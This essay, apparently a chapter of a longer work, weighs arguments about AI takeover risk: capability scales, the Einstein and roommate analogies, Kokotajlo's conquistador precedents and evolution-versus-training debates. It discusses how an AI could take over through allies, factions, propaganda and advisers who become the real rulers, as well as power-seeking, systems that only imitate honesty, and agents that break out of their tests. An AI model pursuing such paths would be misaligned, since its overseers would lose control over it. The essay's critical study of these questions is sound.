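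A fairer starting point is 2024, when Yudkowsky thinks AI reached the village idiot's level. AI went from there to Olympiad gold in about a year, far less than the decades chess took but far more than a day. The Olympiad's contestants are gifted schoolchildren, not Einsteins, so this covers only part of the distance. It is still enough to rule out AI going from village idiot to Einstein in weeks or hours, at least in mathematics and for systems built this way.

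### One line for many abilities

Results in mathematics may overstate AI's general ability. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects, a few months after AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This gap makes it hard to place the systems of 2025 on Yudkowsky's line.

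An AI system might solve 95% of the Tier 4 problems but meet the professional standard on only 20% of the freelance projects, while a freelance designer might solve none of the problems but meet the standard on 90% of the projects. To rank the two on one scale, we can give mathematics a share w of the total score and freelance work the rest. The system then scores 95w + 20(1 − w), and the designer scores 90(1 − w). The system ranks higher if w is more than about 0.42 and lower if it is less, but no fact about the system or the designer determines what w should be.

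In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the general case against such scales. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that there are far too many goals and environments to weight them in a non-arbitrary way. A system can therefore make silly mistakes and still have outstanding general intelligence, or score highly on an IQ test without having it. Humans are uneven too, finding language easy and long multiplication hard, but we treat our own pattern of strengths as the standard.

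This is a good objection to the chart as a picture of progress. There may never be a day when AI is at the village idiot's level, because it can be hopeless at one task and better than Einstein at another. The objection is less of a problem for the idea of superintelligence, because a system that did better than people at every task would rank above them however anyone weighted the tasks. The ranking is arbitrary only while AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as it is now.

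During that period, the order in which AI systems gain abilities matters more than their average ability. A system that could break into computer networks but couldn't manage a freelance design project might look mediocre on a single scale and still be dangerous.

### LeCun's counterexample

Even a system far more intelligent than Einstein would be less worrying if it had no interest in power. In October 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) quotes his argument that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither.

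The argument treats Einstein's modest position as evidence that he didn't want power, which works only if brilliant people who want power usually get it. If they do, that is a reason to worry about any intelligent machine that came to want power. If they don't, Einstein could have wanted power and failed to get it, so his modest position is not evidence of what he wanted.

In 1952 the Israeli government offered Einstein the presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he refused it. This is better evidence for LeCun's view. Einstein was a brilliant man who didn't much want to rule, so he is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence always brings a desire to dominate.

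Few of the people LeCun was answering think that. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a system might seek it without valuing it for its own sake. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review this in *Artificial Intelligence* as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk.

In 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging the American government to take an interest in uranium. He wanted to influence a powerful state because something he cared about depended on it, not because he wanted to dominate anyone.

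For most of his career, though, Einstein didn't need much influence. A theoretical physicist needs paper, time and colleagues, and running a country would have interfered with his work. His example is therefore a fair reply to people who jump from "power is useful" to "any intelligent system will try to take over". Seeking power also takes effort and can fail. Whether the benefits would outweigh the effort and risk for an AI system depends on how ambitious its goal is, how easily it could gain resources, and whether people would notice and stop it. Einstein's circumstances don't help us judge any of these.

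LeCun mentions other scientists too, but adding more scientists wouldn't make the sample representative, because people who want power tend to go into politics or business. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 brilliant people want power, and that a tenth of those 300 become scientists, along with six-tenths of the other 700. The scientists then include 30 people who want power and 420 who don't, so fewer than 7% of them want it, compared with 30% of the whole group. Anyone who judged brilliant people by the scientists would underestimate the share who want power by a factor of more than four. Someone who judged them by a list of clever dictators would overestimate it.

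A researcher could avoid this by measuring intelligence and desire for power in a random sample of people. But even if the two turned out to be unrelated, the result would describe humans, whose motives were shaped by evolution, whereas AI systems get theirs from training. LeCun also said that developers could give machines a "moral character" that would stop them going rogue. That is a claim about what training can achieve, and if it is true, it supports his conclusion without the comparison to Einstein.

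### The brilliant roommate

In the talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski disputes the assumption that any intelligent system will want to improve itself and conquer the galaxy. His counterexample is his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. He says such a system might do little except persuade us to bring it brownies.

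The roommate shows that great ability can go with very little ambition. Gray accepts this in his reply for MIRI and takes it as a hopeful sign, because it suggests that developers could build capable systems that pursue only limited tasks. He doubts they will get such systems by accident, because companies make money from systems that solve more problems faster, and nobody would pay for one that only played games. He also argues that a system that maximises something is easier to specify than a lazy one.

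The commercial point has held up well. A company would retrain or drop a system that behaved like the roommate, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that keep working on a task for hours. The point about specification is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers don't write its goals as a formula. The roommate is a poor guide to the kind of system developers will release, because they choose which systems to keep, and he is just one person whom nobody selected.

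Idleness isn't complete protection either, because a player who wants to go on playing needs electricity, an internet connection and someone to pay the subscription. If his landlord threatened to cut off the power, even the roommate would have a reason to act.

### One Einstein or thousands

The roommate did little by choice, but Cegłowski also argues that a hard-working genius would achieve little alone. He cites the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor makes a radio out of coconuts but he and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. He adds that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. Cegłowski concludes that people who fear AI wrongly think intelligence belongs to single minds, when it is spread across a whole civilisation.

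Gray thinks this argument supports the opposite conclusion. In his reply for MIRI, he suggests picturing a data centre as "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is one thin computer in a rack) rather than one colossal Einstein. A single rack would hold several villages of Einsteins, all sharing what they learned and starting with everything humanity has written down.

He uses doctors to illustrate what pooled experience might mean. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) deals with about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of NHS records would have the equivalent of roughly fifty thousand years in practice. The arithmetic is right, but a record leaves out some of what happened during the visit, and fifty thousand years of routine cases would teach a doctor much less than fifty thousand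 times what one year does.

Einstein's actual career gives some support to each side. He built general relativity on Riemann's geometry, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn, and on other people's measurements. That supports Cegłowski's claim that great work depends on a civilisation. But most of what Einstein needed was in books and papers, which language models have already been trained on, so a system in a data centre is much less isolated than a person on a desert island. It does depend on people for its chips and electricity, and as long as it does, they can turn off the power.

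Neither analogy shows how much a thousand Einsteins would achieve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets out several possibilities, including an intelligence explosion and its opposite, which he calls a "fizzle". In a fizzle, the easy discoveries have already been made and results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Engineers build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but going from a thousand of them to a million only doubles their output, and they aren't worth the cost.

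Yudkowsky explains the difference using the first nuclear reactor, adding in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood uranium well enough to work out in advance when the reaction would start to sustain itself. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI, so he uses the reactor only to explain what people need to find out.

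Some parts of a project also can't go faster, however many minds work on it. If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a project and waiting for experiments takes the rest, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish only ten times sooner. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. A thousand more Einsteins would still have had to wait for the eclipse, although they might have thought of a different test. Copies of an AI should help most where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in mathematics. How fast AI has recently progressed in mathematics is therefore a doubtful guide to how fast it will progress in medicine or engineering.

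## Do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show that a small force can take over a society?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI system could take over without godlike powers. A data centre full of Einsteins would start out with almost none of the world's money, land or weapons, so some people think it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over.

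### Three conquests

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 men, 62 of them on horseback | Usually about 1,000 men, with more support from home |
| Opponent | The Aztec Empire, several million people | The Inca Empire, perhaps 10 million people | Port cities and fleets around the Indian Ocean |
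| Time taken | 1519 to 1521 | 1532 to 1533 for the capital, 1572 for the last resistance | 1506 to 1513, by Kokotajlo's account |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | Smallpox, before the invasion | None that helped him |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The Aztecs drove him out, but he came back with a huge army of local allies and destroyed the city. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed him, governed through him for some months and then killed him. Afonso seized ports so that Portugal could control the trade passing through them, but he didn't try to conquer whole empires.

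Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the place, is only somewhat better in technology and cunning, and quarrels internally. Cortés, for example, had to defeat an army that his own governor had sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system might therefore be able to take over without swarms of tiny robots if it had better software for drones and cyberattacks, was good at propaganda and learned quickly. He also imagines a war between two groups of humans in which one group has AI advisers, and the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side.

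He wrote that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and that his argument was suggestive but "doesn't prove anything about AI".

He used three cases because one great conqueror might be a genius or just lucky, but three from the same corner of Europe within a few decades seem to need a common explanation. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro and predicted that there would be others like them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, he says he found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. The prediction came true, but this is weak evidence because he searched only for successful conquerors, which left out any who failed. The cases also aren't independent, because Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out.

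### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro's invasion, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In late 1520, smallpox devastated Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor. Kokotajlo responded by adding a qualification to his thesis, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the qualification after reading what he called three giant history books.

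He had argued in the discussion that disease could change the result only by a factor of ten or so. If disease destroyed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' strength, the invading force had effectively beaten a society 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times, which is still remarkable. This assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. A society that loses its ruler, many of its commanders and the people who bring in the harvest may be unable to organise a defence, however many people are left.

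Nobody knows how many people had died by the time the Spaniards attacked. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts the Inca toll at about 200,000, or roughly 2% of the population, while one of the critics quoted a figure of 60% to 90% within a few years. If the lower figure is right, the deaths of the emperor and his heir mattered far more than the loss of soldiers.

The order of events in Mexico gives some support to each side. Cortés reached the capital in November 1519, long before the smallpox epidemic, and Kokotajlo thinks he effectively ruled the empire for several months. But the Aztecs expelled him on 30 June 1520 and killed about half of his Spaniards. His successful attack came after the epidemic, but by then he also had more allies and a small fleet on the lake around the city, so the order of events doesn't show how much difference disease made. Lecture notes from the University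 of Warwick, *The Conquest of the Mainland*, add that the epidemic must have struck his allies too, and that many historians doubt his story of taking Moctezuma captive.

Kokotajlo published his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* before he read the first of his three histories. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he judged that he had been right, and that the chance might even have been above 50%. Few people who argue from history publish their predictions first. However, he graded his own predictions, and he relied on William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, which the Warwick notes list under the old "triumphalist narrative".

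Kokotajlo's threshold was also too low to justify dropping the qualification. If Cortés had a 50% chance of winning with smallpox and would have had a 10% chance without it, smallpox made him five times as likely to win. Kokotajlo concluded that the disease mattered in Peru mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and started the civil war. A civil war is a clear case of chaos and disruption, so his own reading seems a good reason to keep those words.

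### Allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards made up about 1% of the army, or less. Many of the local warriors came from Tlaxcala, a rival state, and had reasons to fight the Aztecs, who demanded tribute and captives for sacrifice.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that a few outnumbered Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly summarised his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". A reviewer for Times Higher Education complained in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) that hardly anyone still believed some of the myths Restall disputes, but the myth of the small conquering force has lasted better than most. Wiener (2019), in *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*,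 opens an interview by asking how "a mere 167 Spaniards" conquered an empire of 10 million.

Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, compares two sets of Spanish marches through the Peruvian Andes that come close to an experiment on how much the allies mattered. In 1533 Pizarro took 300 to 500 Spaniards to the Inca capital, Cuzco, and lost five or six of them. In 1536 he sent five expeditions from Lima to break the Inca siege of Cuzco. Inca armies wiped out four and chased the fifth back to the coast. The Spaniards had much the same horses and steel in both years, and used some of the same roads.

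Mikecz attributes the difference mainly to local support. In 1533 communities along the road fed the Spaniards, scouts told them what was ahead, and a caravan of porters, servants and soldiers, which he estimates at more than 10,000 people, travelled with them. No writer of the time gave a number, so he works from clues such as the 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver that had to be carried. By 1536 many of these allies had changed sides.

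The comparison is imperfect, because the Incas had also spent three years learning how the Spaniards fought. At Cuzco they dug holes in the streets and flooded them to stop the horses. Even so, about 200 Spaniards held out with the help of thousands of native allies.

Help from Europe mattered less, but Cortés and Pizarro both gained Spanish soldiers after their expeditions began. Cortés absorbed the survivors of the force sent to arrest him, which had been twice the size of his own. Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, stayed in Panama to raise a second wave of soldiers. Lakeman puts the eventual number of Spaniards at over 1,000 in each conquest. The Spanish in Peru lost four expeditions and kept fighting, which Pizarro's original 168 men could not have done without reinforcements.

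Kokotajlo mentions the allies himself and thinks they help his argument, because an AI system could recruit people too. This is a fair reply, but it makes the conquests examples of a small group leading a very large force.

### Technology, cunning or factions

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to a combination of technology and strategic and diplomatic cunning. The historical evidence suggests that they also depended on local factions willing to join a newcomer. Each factor leads to a different expectation about AI, so it matters which was most important.

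Technology is a strong candidate for explaining the conquests. Horses, steel and disciplined formations gave the Spaniards a large advantage on open ground, and one military historian quoted in the discussion thinks almost any Old World farming society would have had the same advantage. Guns mattered less, as Cortés had only 13 muskets. Many of his men also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, though this can't be tested. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese had a smaller technological advantage on land, but their warships outclassed almost any they met.

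If technology decided the conquests, the danger from AI depends on how far the best-equipped side gets ahead of everyone else. A world in which many countries and companies had similar systems would be fairly safe from a takeover by any one of them.

Kokotajlo thinks the cunning came mostly from experience. The Spaniards had already subdued other peoples in the Caribbean. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, and Atahualpa came to Pizarro's ambush with a lightly armed escort. No AI system would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of it. On this reading, a system could be dangerous without new weapons if it understood people much better than they understood it.

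The danger would also shrink as people learned from earlier incidents. Dutch traders warned the Japanese government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open. Japan had to accept unequal treaties, but it kept its independence and soon modernised its army. People today have had more warning than the Incas did, since AI companies have published accounts of agents breaking out of their tests. These accounts help only if later systems behave similarly.

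A third possibility is that factions decided the outcome. Kokotajlo comes close to this view in his talk when he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and people join the side they expect others to join. On this view, even an AI system with modest abilities could gain a great deal of power if rival companies or governments each saw an advantage in granting it. Agreements between those rivals would then help more than tighter containment of the system.

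The events of 1536 favour the third reading, at least for Peru, because the Spaniards kept their technology and most of their experience but did far worse without their allies. Technology and cunning still help explain why anyone wanted the Spaniards as allies, since nobody would have started a revolt with the help of 500 ordinary travellers. The conquests probably needed all three, which would make them harder to repeat than any single explanation suggests.

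The historian John Elliott, whom the Warwick notes quote, argues that the empires fell quickly because they were centralised. Once the Spaniards held the ruler and the capital, they could use the existing systems for collecting tribute and giving orders. The Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, resisted for far longer. Modern societies have many separate centres of power, but much of what they do also runs on software from a few companies.

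All three readings share a weakness with the gorilla comparison, because the Aztecs didn't build Cortés. They couldn't examine him before he landed or switch him off, whereas an AI system would have to get past its developers before it could play one faction against another. This protection weakens if people come to depend on the system before they notice anything wrong, which is how Kokotajlo's AI advisers would gain power. The analogy also assumes that the system would seek control. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a 2024 essay that makes a similar argument, acknowledges that it assumes a failure of alignment.

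### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected critics to say he had cherry-picked his cases. He argued that the conquistadors didn't have many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

Several Spanish expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521, but the inhabitants drove his men off and fatally wounded him. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Pizarro set out with 84 men in 1524 and turned back. His second expedition, which began in 1526 with more than 160 men, located the Inca Empire but ran out of supplies. His third conquered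 it, so as with the emu campaign, a first failure didn't settle the outcome. Pizarro counts as one success in one if we count conquerors, and as one in three if we count expeditions.

Afonso's record is also more mixed than the table suggests. In 1513 he attacked Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed to take it, so he never completed his plan to close off the ocean's trade. In 1521 a Chinese fleet expelled the Portuguese from a base near present-day Hong Kong. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions points out that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and became one minor power among many in India.

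Other conquests succeeded but took far longer. The Spaniards began their invasion of Yucatán in 1527 and didn't defeat the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. The English East India Company was founded in 1600 and won its first large territory only after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. In that battle, about 3,000 of its soldiers beat an army of perhaps 50,000, largely because an opposing commander had agreed to change sides.

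The same critic thinks "conquest" is the wrong word even for Mexico and Peru, where most people lived outside real Spanish control for generations. Kokotajlo answers that the important question is how long the invaded have before they can no longer throw the invaders out. That is the right question to ask about AI too, but the answer is easy to misjudge in hindsight. The Incas still had a chance well after the date most accounts give for their defeat. Pizarro had held Cuzco for more than two years when the Incas besieged both it and Lima, and Mikecz thinks they brought the Spanish enterprise close to collapse.

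A fair sample would include every armed party of fewer than 2,000 outsiders that entered a society at least a hundred times its size between 1400 and 1900. For each one, a researcher would record the gap in technology, any epidemic, any existing civil war, how much the two sides knew about each other, and who was in control five and fifty years later. Parties that came to trade because conquest looked hopeless would need their own category, because without them the sample would contain only societies that somebody had thought weak enough to attack.

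Such a sample would include striking successes besides Kokotajlo's three, such as Plassey. It would also include people like William Walker, an American adventurer who arrived in Nicaragua in 1855 with about 60 men, at the invitation of one side in a civil war. He made himself president the next year. The neighbouring countries then united against him, and he was out of power by the middle of 1857. Like Cortés, Walker found a divided society and willing allies, but his opponents combined in time to stop him.

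### What the conquests establish

The cases do refute the view Kokotajlo set out to refute, that a newcomer must be able to beat everybody at once to take over a society. Cortés and Pizarro were never stronger than the rest of Mexico or Peru combined, yet they or their successors came to rule both. Smallpox and allies helped them, but the view is still false. One counterexample is enough to refute it, so how the cases were selected doesn't matter here.

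A small group can take over a much larger society if it has real advantages, the society is already divided, and many people in that society fight on the group's side. None of the three conquests shows a small force defeating a society that was united and forewarned.

The conquests do not establish how likely an AI takeover is. The two great American empires both fell, but two attempts would both succeed a quarter of the time even if each had only an even chance. A complete sample of attempts would give a better estimate for sixteenth-century adventurers, but it would still be unclear whether that estimate applied to an AI system. Kokotajlo concludes that a takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. The conquests support that conclusion, but they fall well short of showing that such a takeover is probable.

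*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a different precedent for a sudden AI takeover, the military coup that overthrew Chile's elected government on 11 September 1973. Chile's generals were insiders whom the state had armed and trusted, so their position was closer than the conquistadors' to that of an AI system that a government or company already relies on. Coup attempts fail about as often as they succeed, and even successful ones can be reversed. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, while the Aztec and Inca empires were never restored.

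## What do comparisons with evolution, pets and children show about an AI's goals?

The conquistadors came to America for gold and land. Comparing an AI system to them assumes that it would also want something that brings it into conflict with the people around it. That depends on how training shapes its goals, so people trying to predict the result compare training with other processes that shape what a mind wants, such as natural selection, dog breeding and childhood.

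### The sucralose argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, compare training with natural selection. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener about 600 times as sweet as sugar that gives the body almost no energy.

1. Natural selection spread whichever genes left the most copies of themselves.
2. Our ancestors were often short of energy, and sweet foods such as fruit and honey supplied it, so people who liked sweetness left more descendants.
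3. Those descendants inherited a liking for a taste. They didn't inherit a desire to spread their genes, which nobody had heard of.
4. People later learned enough chemistry to make something with the taste and without the energy.
5. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction could not have predicted this.
6. Developers reward an AI system for certain results, and it may come to want things that merely accompanied those results in training. When it is far more capable, it may get those things in ways its developers never imagined.

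In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Overcoming Bias, 2025), Hanson's paraphrase of the argument also includes ice cream, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail.

The argument depends on the fact that selection acts on behaviour, and different desires can lead to the same behaviour. An ancestor who liked sweetness and one who wanted energy would both have chosen fruit over leaves. Their choices would differ only once sweet food without energy was available. AI training is clearly similar in this respect, because it scores a system's outputs, and two systems with different aims can give the same outputs.

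The comparison with evolution isn't needed to show that a machine can learn a goal other than the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue for the stronger claim that a very capable system's aims would end up far from the intended ones and that nobody could foresee what they would be.

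### How far people have strayed

There are about eight billion people, so it seems odd to call humans a failure of natural selection. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that humans are a success by the only measure that matters to the comparison. It adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way. We don't, but this is weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows only one species on Earth has built a civilisation.

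A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* replies that people obviously don't leave as many copies of their genes as they could, often know it, and don't mind. As evidence for this, Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, that sperm banks have to pay donors and that births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from about three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

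Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about how many people there are and the other is about what people are trying to do. Sucralose is a mild case by either measure, since people who put it in their coffee still eat, and it has hardly affected how many children they have. Contraception has had a much larger effect on family size.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the gap will grow as technology gives people more options. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that prevented every illness without changing the child's personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept, which would show that they care about children and not about genes. An AI system that was only roughly friendly might likewise find something that satisfied its version of friendliness but that no human would want. But parents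 have never been offered this choice, so the example is only as convincing as the guess about what they would do.

The title of Hanson's review points to another difficulty. If nobody can predict what a mind will want far outside the conditions that shaped it, our own distant descendants may also come to want things we would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably answer that our descendants would at least start with human brains. But their argument would then depend on how AI systems differ from people, which we can't learn from the history of sweeteners.

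The book also illustrates the argument with Mink, an invented chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), by Scott Alexander, summarises the versions of the story. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. In a version with one complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners. In another, with a larger complication, it prefers angry partners to happy ones, for no reason anyone could have guessed. The stories illustrate what "unpredictable" means here, but they can't show how likely any of these outcomes is.

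### Pope's two training runs

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the evolution argument compares the wrong things. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he distinguishes the instructions that set up a learning process from the place where the learner stores what it has learned. An AI system stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, while a person stores it in the connections between brain cells.

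| AI system | Counterpart in the evolution argument | Counterpart for Pope |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | None | Genes |
| Weights | Genes | Connections in the brain |
| Process that adjusts the weights | Natural selection | Learning during one life |
| Training data and tasks | The ancestral environment | A person's experiences |
| Use after training | The modern environment | No clear counterpart, since people never stop learning |

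Pope compares a hunter on the savannah and a shopper in a supermarket to two separate training runs, because each began life having learned almost nothing and they then learned from different experiences. People who worry about AI are usually thinking of a single system that behaves well in training and differently afterwards. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does in two settings, so Pope thinks the evolution argument makes AI look less predictable than it is.

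He also has a simpler explanation for why people seek out ice cream. Eating it activates reward circuits they were born with, which leads them to seek out more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers often score a system with another trained model and don't know exactly what that model scores highly.

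Pope's objection works better for some of the book's examples than for others. Someone who was already an adult when sucralose went on sale in the 1990s could enjoy it at the first sip, which is a case of a single, already trained brain encountering something new. Pope could reply that the person would keep buying it only because the first sip was rewarding, which amounts to further training. An AI system that kept learning while in use would also get further training, but a model whose weights stay fixed after release would not.

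In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that developers also train a series of new systems, each more capable than the last and trained on different data. He isn't comforted by the possibility that small differences between training runs can produce very different aims. He also argues that evolution must provide some evidence about AI. If people had turned out to be devoted to spreading their genes, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so it must be at least slightly bad news that they didn't.

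Pope replied that an observation is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. He was discussing humanity's sudden rise in capability, but the same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training in general produces stray aims, and that if it does, humans were certain to stray from reproduction. If peculiarities of natural selection gave humans a 95% chance of straying even if the theory were false, then observing that they strayed raises the theory's probability to only about 51%. If that chance was 50%, the theory's probability rises to about 67%. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the evidence isn't zero, but Pope may be right that it is tiny.

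Pope thinks the peculiarities of evolution explain nearly everything. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that the company is run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could learn only to avoid landmines. This story is itself an analogy, and Pope assumes the point in dispute, that AI training has no comparable dangers of its own.

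### What developers can do and natural selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, criticised the book in 2025 for another reason. He argued that developers try to make systems behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas natural selection was not directed at producing creatures that would pursue reproduction in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also adjust its behaviour in much finer detail than natural selection could, examine its inner workings to some extent, and train away any general desire for power, which natural selection often favoured.

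Defenders of the book reply that he treats one premise as the whole argument. They say evolution shows only that the link between training and aims is complicated. The book's conclusion also depends on the claims that developers will miss some of the problems, that their fixes won't hold, and that other problems will appear only after a system has thought about its own goals or built further systems.

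This is a fair account of how the argument could work, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to MacAskill. Evidence on whether developers can find and fix problems has to come from AI research, not evolution, because nobody was inspecting our ancestors.

The defenders use a different comparison for the claim about fixes, in which a ruler gives his general one more soldier each day and watches for signs of disloyalty. The general's good behaviour with ten soldiers is weak evidence of what he will do when he has enough for a coup. This is a good reason to distrust tests of a system that already has a motive to wait. But the story assumes that motive by using a general who might want to rule, so it can't show that training would produce one.

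Both sides agree that training gives finer control than natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the human genome holds around 750 megabytes in about 3 billion DNA bases. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve the score, then adjusts all of them.

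The supplement argues that this makes matters worse. Genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so a tendency to be actually honest was a compact way to make people seem honest. A model can hold a huge number of separate habits, so it could learn to look honest wherever that scores well, without caring about honesty.

Pope draws the opposite conclusion. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it, but a language model learns a great deal about human values from its training text. Training could then directly make the model pursue those values. Both outcomes seem possible. Finer control helps developers produce whatever their scoring rewards, so it is an advantage only if the scoring distinguishes a system that values honesty from one that only imitates it.

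### A childhood instead of a species

Pope thinks learning within one human life is a better comparison than evolution. A child's brain and a language model both seem to learn partly by predicting what comes next and partly from reward, and both change through many small adjustments. This comparison is also more hopeful, because most children grow up to care about at least some other people. In a footnote, though, Pope says he doesn't find human learning especially informative, only far more informative than evolution.

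How hopeful the comparison with children is depends on what children are born with. Answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a way of learning. He adds that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, think learning matters less, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. If kindness is largely inborn, the fact that most children become kind is weak evidence about whether a machine that starts without human genes would become kind too.

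Parents also have less control than developers, who choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that bullying, cheating and lying can feel good to a child whatever the parents say, because parents can't change what the child's brain rewards. But the essay notes that narrow training can cause sweeping changes in a model's behaviour, while a few new experiences rarely change people in this way.

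A human life can also illustrate the alarming side of the argument. Alexander's review mentions someone who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants ordinary things. After trying heroin once, she may want something else. She is still the same person, so the objection about separate training runs doesn't apply. However, her brain does keep learning, and most people who could take heroin never do. Comparing AI training to childhood instead of evolution therefore doesn't settle the matter, because human lives include both stable affection and addiction.

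### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Even a charming animal whose owner does everything right can tear someone's face off when it grows up. In 2009, for example, a chimpanzee named Travis, who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, mauled a friend of his owner.

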